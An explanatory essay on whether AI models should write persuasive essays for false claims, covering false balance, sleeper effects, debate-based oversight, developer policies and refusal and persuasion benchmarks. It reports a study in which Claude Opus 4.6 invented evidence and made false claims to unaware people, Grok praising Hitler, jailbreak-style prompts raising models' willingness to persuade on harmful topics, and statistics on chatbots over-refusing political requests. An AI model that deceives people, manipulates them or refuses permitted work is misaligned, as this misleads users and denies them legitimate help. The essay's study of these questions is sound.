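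Readers like that parent might learn more from a page that explains what both sides accept and which study would settle the rest than from two opposed essays. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did about 6 percent better when two models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated. Stronger judges did slightly better with a debate. The experiment did not test human readers.

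### Equal room for a refuted claim

Readers who see a reply printed next to the essay may wrongly conclude that experts are divided, an effect known as false balance.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this with four economic statements, one of them about a carbon tax. In a panel of leading American economists, 93 percent agreed that such a tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. Koehler showed people the percentages for one of the four statements. Some people also read comments from two economists, one who agreed with the statement and one who disagreed.

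On statements that nearly all the economists accepted, people who read the two comments thought the panel agreed less than people who hadn't read them did, and they were less likely to say it agreed enough to guide policy. This happened even though they could see the exact percentages and Koehler had told them that each side would get one comment. The comments made little difference on statements that divided the panel.

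Presenting both sides of the carbon tax can therefore be fair about the policy, which is still contested, but mislead readers about one of the facts it depends on.

Koehler ran similar experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked a film and estimated its average score. In one version, reading one glowing review and one harsh one lowered estimates for acclaimed films only from 90.0 to 88.4 out of 100. In another, where participants had to rate each review and so presumably read it properly, the estimates were 88.9 without reviews and 84.0 with them. These effects are small, and Koehler mostly measured people's impression of the experts, not their own opinion. He also describes experiments by Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and colleagues on newspaper articles about vaccines and autism. Readers of "balanced" articles thought experts were less certain and more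 divided than did readers of articles that gave only the dominant scientific view.

Imundo and Rapp (2021) found the same pattern for climate change in three experiments. Contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement even when the consensus view appeared beside them, regardless of the contrarian's expertise. People already underestimate that agreement. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, about 97 percent of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but the public put the figure at around 57 to 67 percent.

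One remedy that helped was a statement stressing the broader consensus. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* says that participants gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading one. Such a statement probably reduces the problem without removing it, since Koehler's participants had exact percentages and still misjudged them.

### When two sides inform and when they mislead

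An opponent helped in Khan's experiment and hurt in Koehler's because people could infer different things from the presence of a second side. Khan's judges knew that one of two answers was right and that each would get an advocate, so they could learn nothing from the fact that an answer had a defender and had to look at the arguments. Newspaper readers usually assume that an editor gave a view space because it deserved some. *The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* argues that this inference is reasonable, because the report may be the only evidence a lay reader has about a specialised subject. Dover's biology pupils were in a similar position to these readers.

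Whether a debate helps also depends on how much of the audience is right beforehand. In the Covid experiment, debates misled judges with mainstream views in about 13 percent of the cases where they had been right, and corrected them in about 43 percent of the cases where they had been wrong. Since 64 out of 100 judgments were right to begin with, the debates improved accuracy overall. If 95 out of 100 had been right, debates with the same rates would have turned about 13 right judgments wrong and corrected 2 wrong ones, leaving 84 right. On these figures, a debate does more harm than good once more than about 76 percent of the audience already has the right answer.

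It would presumably be harder to make people doubt something that 95 percent of them knew, so the real loss should be smaller. But a debate can inform readers when the question puzzles most of them, whereas hardly any readers need correcting about whether the Earth is flat. A writer who has to answer a flat-earther should first say how much evidence each side has, then go through the arguments.

### Who wrote it and whether it is true

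A caveat is shorter than a rival essay. Several governments have considered requiring one kind of caveat, a label saying that an AI produced the text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some got no information about the author.

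The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Of the people who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, but the AI label made no clear difference to how far their views moved. The estimated effect compared with no label was 0.1 points, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 2 points. With or without the AI label, people rated the message as equally accurate and were about as willing to share it.

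This does not quite settle the question for the vaccine essay, because Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had firm views on, corrected the factual errors by hand before anyone read the messages, and described the AI as an expert. A plainer label on a false essay might have more effect. Still, the result makes sense, because a sound argument about college athletes is sound no matter who wrote it.

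*Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone photographed a real flood, so learning that an AI made the picture removes the evidence.

Labeling text as AI-written can also make accurate text less persuasive. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, three studies by Ji and Zhang tested AI-written corrections of health misinformation. The label made the corrections less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. An honest answer about vaccines could carry the same label as a misleading essay about them.

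A note saying that the essay does not express the assistant's own view is a little more informative, because the reader learns that the essay is performative. That matters for whether anyone has lied to her. But she can accept that the writer had an assigned side and still find the case convincing. Only a statement such as "this claim is false, and very large studies have found no link" gives her a reason to reject the conclusion.

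### Warnings that come loose

Even a warning that a message is false may wear off. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it had influenced them more after nine weeks than after five days. Psychologists call this delayed increase a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people at first have a reason to discount the message, such as distrust of its source, and that this reason later affects them less while they still remember the arguments.

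People don't necessarily forget the warning. In Hovland's later experiments, they could still name the untrustworthy source when asked, but apparently no longer thought of it when they thought about the topic.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the research on this effect. Nearly all the messages were one-sided and written, and most of the written ones were one or two pages long, much like an assistant's essay. Among people given a reason to discount the message, agreement rose by only about 0.08 standard deviations on average between the first measurement and the second, typically a little over two weeks later. That would move an average reader to about the 53rd percentile.

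The rise was larger when the message and the warning had both made a strong impression, when readers were able and motivated to think about the arguments, and when the warning came after the message. The worst case, in which a careful reader works through a persuasive essay and finds the disclaimer at the bottom, fits these conditions fairly well.

A 1978 experiment by Charles Gruder and colleagues, included in the analysis, compared different warnings placed after a message. The figures are in standard deviations.

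| Warning after the message | Effect of the message at first | Later rise in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A note that the conclusion is false, without repeating it | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| A note that repeats the conclusion and calls it wrong | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| The second note plus a statement meant to provoke resistance | −0.02 | 0.39 |

The strongest warning eliminated the message's effect at first, but most of the effect seems to have returned later. Adding the two columns gives rough totals of 0.45, 0.38 and 0.37, so the warnings differed much less in the end than at the start. The groups were too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but the results are a good reason to distrust any test of a disclaimer that measures belief only right after reading.

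Moving the warning to the top should help, because readers can then doubt the arguments while reading them. But it cannot help someone who later sees the essay without the warning. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study that found warnings on fake news helped only briefly, gives the example of a friend who forwards the same article without its "disputed" tag.

### What a correction leaves behind

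Some readers will see the correction only after they have used the false claim to make sense of something. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a storage closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers understood and remembered the correction but still used the paint to explain things such as the thick smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

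One explanation is that people build a mental model of what happened as they read. If a correction removes the cause of the fire, the model no longer explains why the fire started, and a discredited cause may seem better than none. Johnson and Seifert found that a correction worked better when it included evidence of another cause, in this case arson.

Timing may matter for the same reason. *The continued influence effect and situation models*, which reports evidence for this kind of explanation, compares people who learn early how credible a source is with people who learn it late. The early group can build it into their model of the event. The late group should store it as a separate memory that soon loses its connection to the story, so the experimenters waited 45 minutes before testing them.

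A parent who has read the vaccine essay may have a model too. Suppose her son stopped using the few words he knew some weeks after his measles vaccine. Telling her only that vaccines do not cause autism removes her explanation for the timing without offering another. A better correction would offer one by adding that parents often first notice signs of autism at about that age, whether or not the child has had the vaccine.

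### When someone copies the essay

All these protections work only if they reach the reader with the essay or soon after it. A user who wants to mislead people can easily delete a caveat, and a well-meaning user may lose it by copying only the paragraphs she likes. A rebuttal in a separate essay is just as easy to omit. If the assistant rebuts each false claim in the next sentence, the user has to rewrite the essay to remove the rebuttals. That version is much less useful as a persuasive essay, which is partly why it is safer.

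The table shows what the experiments measured, except for its last column, which is a judgment about how texts spread. The experiments did not track essays from one website to another.

| Protection | Measured effect | If someone copies the essay elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent of equal skill | People were right 88% of the time with two advocates and 78% with one on questions about stories, and 70% and 60% on Covid claims. AI judges sometimes gained nothing. | Lost if the reply is a separate text, harder to remove if it runs through the essay |
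| A statement of how far experts agree | Reduced the weight people gave to climate change deniers, but exact percentages did not fully prevent false balance | Easily lost |
| A label saying that an AI wrote it | No clear effect on the persuasiveness of text, and 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations less belief in claims implied by images | Easily lost |
| A warning that the message is unreliable or false | Can cancel the message's effect at first, after which agreement rises by about 0.08 standard deviations on average | Easily lost |
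| A later correction | Left belief 5.8 points out of 100 below its starting level in the conspiracy experiments, where it was immediate and personal, though people often keep using retracted information | Does not travel with the essay, so each new reader has to come across it |

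## What developers' rules say and what their models write

Most of those protections disappear when someone copies the essay, so a lot depends on whether the assistant agrees to write it. Developers publish two kinds of rules. Some describe how the model should behave, and the developer trains the model to follow them. Others, usually called usage policies, tell customers what they may do with the model and its output. A model can behave as its developer intends while the customer breaks the usage policy, for instance by requesting a practice speech and publishing it as news.

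### Anthropic's line between lying and harm

Anthropic wants Claude to be more honest than most people try to be. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present, nor should it create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading hints. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like a hard constraint, its term for the few rules that allow no exceptions, but does not list it as one.

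Taken literally, these rules would forbid every persuasive essay. An essay against the carbon tax uses selective emphasis when it focuses on energy bills and barely mentions the climate. Anthropic avoids this by applying its honesty rules only to sincere assertions. A requested essay is performative, so Claude can write it without lying. The same goes for brainstorming, finding counterarguments, playing a role, and even telling the user a lie that the user has asked for.

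Anthropic says Claude "might add a caveat" that the essay does not reflect its views. Leaving the caveat optional makes sense if the only question is whether Claude has lied, because the user knows what they asked for. A debater who requests five practice speeches, for example, does not need a caveat on each one.

In Anthropic's tarot example, Claude can explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context shows that the answer is about the practice of tarot. The user can still ask Claude directly whether tarot works. Claude could explain how flat-earthers account for lunar eclipses in the same way. That answer would sincerely and accurately describe what they believe, whereas an essay arguing for a flat Earth would assert the belief itself. Anthropic asks for more care with practices that could hurt someone, such as alternative medicine, but says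 the reason is mostly harm rather than honesty.

The same approach applies to the vaccine essay. Claude's honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts, and they don't settle whether it should help with a task that involves deception. Claude has to decide that by weighing harms and benefits. A research report on manipulation tactics might be fine, while helping someone manipulate another person into self-harm would not be.

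Several of Anthropic's principles favour writing the essay. Anthropic judges Claude less strictly for something a user requested than for something Claude did unprompted, and less strictly for harm that another person goes on to cause than for harm Claude causes directly. It considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, though both may have done wrong. If a parent reads the vaccine essay and cancels an appointment, Claude's position is closer to the teacher's. Anthropic also warns that refusing is never automatically safe, because failing to help has downsides too.

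Other principles count against arguing for false positions. Anthropic does not want Claude to produce "artifacts" that are deceptive or harmful, and its first example of an artifact is an essay. Claude may therefore write an essay without lying and still have produced something deceptive that it should not have made. Claude also has to consider how likely harm is, given the plausible reasons for a request.

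No one could predict from these principles alone whether Claude will write the vaccine essay. Anthropic knows that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules, but generally prefers it because rules can fail in situations their writers did not foresee. But if Claude writes the essay for one person and refuses another, an outsider cannot easily tell which response was the mistake.

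The constitution is clearer about contested political questions. Anthropic asks Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for views it does not hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognise. Debate sets a lower standard, since judges do not check whether a coal miner would recognise his own view in a speech against the carbon tax. Anthropic wants Claude to state the facts plainly on settled questions, and gives the roundness of the Earth as the example. That tells Claude how to answer a question about the Earth's shape, but it does not forbid writing a flat-Earth essay on request.

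### OpenAI's defaults

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions do not cover. The new version has five core values, including honesty and "human agency". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

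*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model may take a side when someone asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively and not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Suppose a user who seems suspicious of vaccines asks whether they cause autism. The model should say that they do not, even if the user would prefer another answer. If the same user asks for an essay arguing that they do, the user has asked the model to take a side, so the default of objectivity no longer determines how it should respond.

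*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. Both use a chain of command that ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its other instructions, then those of developers who build products on the model, and then those of users. Many of the remaining rules are defaults. Users can switch some of them off only by saying so explicitly, while context is enough to override the weakest.

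This structure gives users a lot of freedom to request arguments that OpenAI dislikes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a public framework for model behaviour. OpenAI wants models to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result, and says this is out of respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* similarly said that models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them.

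OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) sets out how a model should handle persuasive writing. The model should, on request, argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, criticise OpenAI for not releasing all its models openly, and try to change the mind of a user who says taxes are bad. It should even argue that Stalin was a good leader, though OpenAI's sample answer begins by noting that his regime killed millions of people. A user could easily delete that opening sentence.

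The rule behind these examples covers requests for "any point of an opinion spectrum". Views on building heights fit that description, but the vaccine claim does not, because it is a false factual claim. OpenAI used "Is the Earth flat?" as an example of a factual question that the model should answer from the best evidence. Like Anthropic's remark about the round Earth, that example covers questions, not requests for essays.

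Two other passages come closer, both in the 2025 version. One said that the model need not be objective in role-play or creative work. The other gave the example of a user writing a satirical article who wanted made-up government statistics. The model should supply them, because a user who asks for invented figures has no reason to expect true ones. By the same reasoning, the model would not be lying to a user who asked for the vaccine essay.

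Debate rules are stricter, since they let a debater argue for a conclusion she doesn't believe but require her evidence to be real. Neither company draws that distinction in its passages on requested falsehoods, though Anthropic's definition could support it. A student who asks Claude for a case against the carbon tax knows that Claude may not share the conclusion, but she probably assumes that the figures are real. If Claude makes one up without telling her, it has deceived her, because she, unlike the satirist, has not agreed to invented figures.

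The companies also disagree about what a lie is. OpenAI's 2025 definition covered statements that mislead third parties as well as users, and withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding. But its rule against lying was only a default, which a developer or user could switch off with an explicit instruction. In one example, a developer tells a chatbot built on GPT-4 to hide this, and the chatbot tells a user that it is not sure whether it runs on GPT-4. Anthropic defines lying more narrowly, but its rule is much harder to switch off. Claude may play a character for a company and decline to say which model is behind it, but it should never directly deny being Claude.

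Under the fixed rules in the 2025 version, the model was supposed to refuse a user who asked for all the reasons to put Christians in camps, and offer to discuss the history of religious persecution instead. That request is close to the Oswego County assignment, so a student there could not have relied on the model to write her memo in favor of the Final Solution. She could have asked it for an example of extremist propaganda with an explanation of why it was harmful, which OpenAI allowed. Hatred towards a group decided these cases, regardless of whether the claims were false.

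### Reasons for a man who believes them

In October 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In one of the new examples, a user writes that television newscasters are speaking directly to him and can read his thoughts. He says this is starting to stress him and asks for help finding reasons they may be targeting him.

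Like the user who asked about Stalin, he wants reasons for one side, but here the model should not supply them. In the reply OpenAI recommends, the model is sympathetic and says it cannot tell him why newscasters would single him out. It adds that some people have experiences like this under a lot of stress, suggests that he talk to a clinician or someone he trusts, and tells him how to reach a crisis line. In OpenAI's example of an unacceptable reply, the model suggests hidden microphones and satellites as explanations.

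The user who asks about Stalin wants an argument, but the man who asks about the newscasters wants an explanation and would take each reason as true. If the model told him about hidden microphones, he would not know that it was only performing, even though he had asked for the reasons. So a request for one side makes an answer performative only if the person asking understands it that way.

In one version of OpenAI's example, the user mentioned the newscasters but showed no distress, and the model was allowed to explore the belief gently and ask about times when the pattern did not hold. In another, he said he was stressed, and OpenAI counted the same kind of reply as flawed because it ignored his distress. The rule was fixed, so he could not switch it off by insisting that he only wanted the arguments.

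The answer in this case is fairly obvious. Suppose instead that a mother is sure a vaccine caused her son's autism and asks for evidence that she is right. She is mistaken, not delusional, and may be quite calm, but she too would take the reasons the model gave as true. OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises like hers.

The October 2026 version adds guidance on requests that users might regret. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. But the model should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. For the mother, this seems to mean that the model should tell her about the large studies even though she did not ask about them. It should not secretly write her a weaker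 case.

Mowshowitz complains that in many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026, several rules lead to the same response. Such examples do not show a model what to do when the rules conflict. The request about the newscasters, though a year older, has some of the same weakness. The mother's request would be a better test because respecting her choices and protecting her children could lead to different replies.

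### What customers may not do

A usage policy can cover how people use a text after the model writes it, which the model often has no information about. OpenAI noted in 2025 that this makes harmful uses such as spam and scams hard to prevent through the model's behaviour. A nurse might use an essay against vaccines to rehearse her replies to worried parents, and an anti-vaccine website might publish the same essay word for word.

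Developers define the forbidden use differently. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, bans misleading claims about harmful health practices when the purpose is to deceive, and allows exceptions for educational, scientific and artistic work. Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models bans creating or promoting disinformation, which it treats as a form of intentional deception. Both rules depend on the customer's purpose, so the nurse would be within them. Anthropic's usage policy, as it stood in 2025, barred customers from producing false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues. Read literally, that would cover the nurse's essay and a flat-Earth essay for a school lesson, although Anthropic presumably does not mean to stop either.

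Google's guidelines for its Gemini app come closest to separating the flat Earth from the vaccine claim. Under them, Gemini should not produce factual errors that could cause serious harm to someone's health, safety or finances, such as medical information that contradicts the scientific consensus. A text breaks this rule only if it is both false and dangerous. A flat-Earth essay doesn't break it because the essay is false but not dangerous. An honest essay against compulsory vaccination may not break it either, because it may contain nothing false.

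xAI, which makes Grok, has published some of the standing instructions it gives the model. In July 2025 these told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line within days, after Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X. The condition about substantiation was sensible, but it left Grok to judge whether a claim met it. Microsoft's draft code of conduct from September 2026 is mostly relevant to refusals. According to THE Journal, it says that a model must fail a task before it works around the rules.

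None of these policies sets a limit on the number of essays. OpenAI's broad commitments come closest. In 2025 it promised not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that this part of the Spec did not change in 2026. An earlier rule, covered in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, was specifically about targeted manipulation of political views. These commitments would apply to someone who ordered a hundred versions of the vaccine essay for a hundred readerships. But if the person requested each version in a separate conversation, each request would look ordinary to the model, and OpenAI would have to monitor accounts to notice the pattern.

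### Tests that count refusals as failures

Several groups have tested what models actually write, some because they worried that chatbots refuse too much. In 2024, researchers at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave leading chatbots 140 requests for posts on controversial subjects. The chatbots refused more than 40 percent. Every chatbot refused to write a post against letting transgender women compete in women's sport, while most wrote one in favour.

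SpeechMap, a website that a pseudonymous programmer launched in 2025, repeats this kind of test on a larger scale. It asks models for arguments on contentious subjects, including politics and national symbols, and another AI model sorts the replies into complete answers, evasions and refusals. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that models gave complete answers to 71.3 percent of requests on average, and Grok 3 to 96.2 percent. Although OpenAI had announced its commitment to intellectual freedom two months earlier, its models had generally become less willing to answer political requests over time. GPT-4.1 was slightly more willing than the models just before it.

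A high score on SpeechMap shows that a model does what the user asks, but not whether the facts in the essay are real. SpeechMap may also penalise a model for hedging that its developer wants. If a model began the Stalin essay with OpenAI's sentence about the millions of deaths, the judging model might reasonably label the essay either complete or evasive.

Anthropic published a different test in November 2025. It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. Each pair asked for the same task from opposing sides, such as an essay supporting a Republican policy and an essay supporting the Democratic alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether a model had put equal effort into both. It also recorded refusals and whether the replies acknowledged opposing arguments.

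| Model | Treated both sides equally | Acknowledged the other side | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for equal treatment and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 percent. The differences among the top models are too small to matter much, especially since one of the compared models did the grading.

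This test would have caught the problem with the posts about women's sport, which SpeechMap's overall rate could obscure. If a model wrote every left-wing essay but only half of the right-wing ones, it would complete 75 percent of the requests, the same as a model that refused a quarter on each side. We can see that the first model favours one side only by comparing the paired requests.

Equal treatment is a good aim for essays about a carbon tax, but not for essays about whether vaccines cause autism. A model that argued both sides of the vaccine question equally convincingly would get a top score for even-handedness, though it could do so only by misusing the evidence. Anthropic chose political topics, so its test does not reward this in practice, but the scoring method would not be safe to use on settled questions.

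### Tests that count compliance as failure

Kowal and colleagues (2025) had the opposite concern to the one behind SpeechMap. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, they introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests whether a model will try to persuade someone, not whether it succeeds. One model plays the persuader and another plays the person it is talking to. The topics range from harmless opinions through conspiracy theories to plainly harmful acts, such as joining a terrorist group. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the persuader tried to persuade.

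Many of the models were often willing to try to persuade people on harmful subjects, and prompts designed to bypass their safety training made some of them more willing. Counting attempts whether or not they succeed is useful here, because a weak model that argues for terrorism has still followed an instruction it should have refused. But arguing for a harmless opinion is not a fault, so the test also requires a judgment about which subjects are harmful. People will agree more readily on the harm of terrorism than on that of some conspiracy theories.

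NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat specific false claims circulating online. Its early audits used requests much like the one for the vaccine essay. In January 2023 it asked ChatGPT for articles, essays and scripts promoting 100 false narratives, and ChatGPT wrote them for 80 of the narratives. Two months later, the newer GPT-4 did so for all 100.

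NewsGuard's later audits test chatbots on ten false claims, with three prompts for each. One asks a neutral question, one assumes the claim is true, and one is written as if by someone trying to spread it. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims in 35 percent of their replies on average, up from 18 percent a year before. Claude did so in 10 percent and Inflection's chatbot in about 57 percent. Over the same year, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero.

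The average combines two different faults. One chatbot might answer every question correctly but write all ten articles that a propagandist requests. It would repeat a false claim in 10 of its 30 replies, or 33 percent. Another might refuse to write the articles but answer all ten neutral questions falsely, and it would also score 33 percent. By Anthropic's definition, only the second chatbot would have made false sincere assertions. It would also be more dangerous for an ordinary user, who would ask an honest question and get a false answer.

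The fall in refusals may explain part of the rise in false replies, since a chatbot that always answers has more chances to be wrong. NewsGuard used to combine non-answers and false replies in an overall "fail rate", so a chatbot could fail the audit for refusing to write propaganda but pass by writing a correction instead.

The next table shows how each test would score two responses to a request for the vaccine essay.

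| Test | Model writes the essay | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechMap | Success | Failure |
| Anthropic's paired requests | Depends on how well it writes the opposite essay | Recorded separately as a refusal |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | An attempt, which is a failure if the subject is harmful | Success if the subject is harmful |
| NewsGuard | Failure | Failure in the older fail rate |

No response would satisfy all of these tests. Training a model to write anything a user requests could raise its SpeechMap score, but would make it do worse on the Attempt to Persuade Eval. The tests can still be useful together if each is used only on subjects it suits. A model that is supposed to present any opinion should not refuse to write about the carbon tax, but its developer may want it to refuse to write the vaccine essay.

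All of these figures describe old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, for example. The tests also don't check whether the evidence is genuine, which a debate judge would want to know. A better test would ask for essays on all four kinds of position, from contested policies to dangerous falsehoods. It would record separately whether the model wrote the essay, made up any sources, and told the user when the claim was false.

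### Where behaviour departs from the rules

Developers admit their models do not always follow the rules. Anthropic says training is difficult and Claude may not match the constitution's ideals. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 Spec, as Constantin reports, and that it is testing new ways to train them in its values.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether 16 models from six developers follow their developers' own rules. It drew more than 100 statements about how models should behave from the developers' documents, generated prompts to test each one, and had each developer's own model judge whether the replies complied. A model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when the developer's own model is the judge, but *SpecEval* found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

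That figure covers behaviour of every kind, so it does not show how often models break the rules on persuasion. It could also be too low, because a judge from the same developer may make the same mistake about a rule as the model and miss the violation. But prompts written to test a rule are probably harder than most of what users ask, which could make the figure higher than the rate in ordinary use.

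Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a couple of weeks after publishing its constitution. In experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told the model to argue for a theory and to invent evidence if that helped. The model complied, and made many false claims to people who did not know about the instruction.

The exemption for persuasive essays does not cover what Claude did there. The researchers had requested the arguments, but Claude was talking to someone who had not asked for them. Anthropic says a business using Claude cannot instruct it to give users false information that could deceive them. Claude should have refused to invent evidence, whoever wrote the instructions.

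GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, though OpenAI's passage on lying at the time didn't require it to. Under that passage, developers could override the honesty default, and the model was supposed to follow their requests "without trying to police the truth". OpenAI's commitment against manipulation may better explain the refusals, or the model may have learned the behaviour from training that had little to do with either passage. This is only one experiment, but the model that deceived users came from the developer with the stricter written rule against deceiving them.

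## Separating the harm of an argument from its falsity

Google's rule on health misinformation covers only texts that are both false and dangerous, but a persuasive text can be either without the other.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| True | An essay arguing that the Earth is round | An accurate leaflet about a landlord who raised rents after a flood, written for an angry crowd outside his house |
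| False | An essay for a science class arguing that the Earth is flat | An essay for a parents' website arguing that vaccines cause autism |

An assistant that refused to argue for anything false would turn away the science teacher but help with the leaflet. One that refused to write anything harmful would do the opposite, which seems right. Both would refuse the vaccine essay, so people who discuss only cases like that can easily miss that falsity and harm are two separate possible reasons for refusing.

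The harm done by an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism depends on who reads it and what they do next, but the claim is false regardless of its readers. An assistant can usually judge from the request alone whether such a claim is true, but it often has to guess who will read the essay and how they will act on it.

Contested positions don't fit in either row. An essay against a carbon tax is neither true nor false as a whole, though the figures in it may be true or false.

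### The same words in print and in front of a mob

Arguments about harm usually start from Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill held that society may force an adult to act, or stop him from acting, only "to prevent harm to others". He thought the adult's own good was a reason to argue with him but not to force him.

Mill thought newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers, the merchants who sold grain, starve the poor. But he thought it could be right to punish someone for putting that opinion to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house, in a speech or on a placard. Mill did not say whether the opinion was true, and it makes no difference to the example, because the dealer would be in just as much danger if he really had hoarded grain.

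An essay on a website is more like the newspaper than the placard, because its readers have time to think and to hear from other people. But a mother whose child has a vaccination appointment tomorrow may not take that time, and she is deciding for the child. Mill meant his principle for adults, and he let people involve others in a risk only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". That condition isn't met here, because the child has not consented and the mother was deceived by the essay.

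Mill was writing about punishment and social pressure. An assistant that declines to write an essay uses neither, and the user can still write it, so declining needs less justification than a ban. It does need some, because if a few companies' assistants do much of the world's drafting, an opinion that none of them will help with becomes harder to express.

Mill also argued that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong. That is a fair objection to training a model to refuse to argue for anything it believes is false. In the 1920s, such a model would have refused to argue that continents move. Mill still allowed people to act on a belief that had survived open attempts to refute it, as long as they didn't use their confidence as a reason to prevent such attempts. So an assistant can tell a parent plainly that vaccines do not cause autism, and it should still help a researcher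 who wants to look for flaws in the studies.

### Lies in court

American judges have had to decide whether the government may punish a lie just for being a lie. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a water board in California, introduced himself at a meeting as a retired marine who had won the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had not won it, and the Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made that lie a crime.

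In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six, rejected the government's view that false statements have no constitutional protection. Laws against perjury, fraud and defamation are valid, but they punish lies that do some damage beyond being false. A witness who lies, for example, threatens the integrity of the court's judgment. The Act punished falsity alone. Kennedy feared that a government with the power to do this could draw up a list of subjects on which lying was a crime.

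Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, thought the government had more reason to restrict false statements than true ones, but still found the Act too broad. He observed that laws against lying nearly always require proof of injury or apply only where injury is likely. He also thought that examining a false statement, even one meant to mislead, can help people find the truth, and gave Socrates's method as an example.

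Even this Act probably would not have covered performative speech. Kennedy assumed that it did not apply to a theatrical performance. According to the court's official summary on FindLaw, Breyer read it as covering only lies told "with intent that they be taken as true".

Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that a lie about a medal has no value, and that Alvarez's own lawyer could not name any truthful speech that the Act would discourage. His argument is strong for medals, since people know whether they have won one, but much weaker for claims about medicine or history, where people who fear punishment for a mistake may keep quiet about things that are true. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law that, according to Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*, punishes people who lie about their military service to get money, property or some other tangible benefit.

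Kennedy preferred that other people counter lies with the truth. This had worked against Alvarez. People ridiculed him online, and a colleague called for him to resign. A public database of medal winners would expose other impostors. But no simple list can expose a misleading vaccine essay, and a correction can protect only the readers it reaches.

Many European countries, including Germany, France and Austria, punish Holocaust denial. In 1994, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on a far-right party's meeting in Munich at which David Irving was due to speak. The authorities had allowed the meeting on condition that nobody there denied the persecution of the Jews, and the court upheld the condition. It held that freedom of opinion does not extend to factual claims that historians have proved false. It also held that denial attacks the dignity of Jews living in Germany, because the persecution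 is part of their identity and affects what other citizens owe them.

The German judges gave falsity more weight than Kennedy did, since in their view a false statement loses a protection. But Germany does not punish people for saying that the Earth is flat, because its law still requires an injury. In Holocaust denial, the courts find that injury in the insult to survivors and their families and in the threat to public peace.

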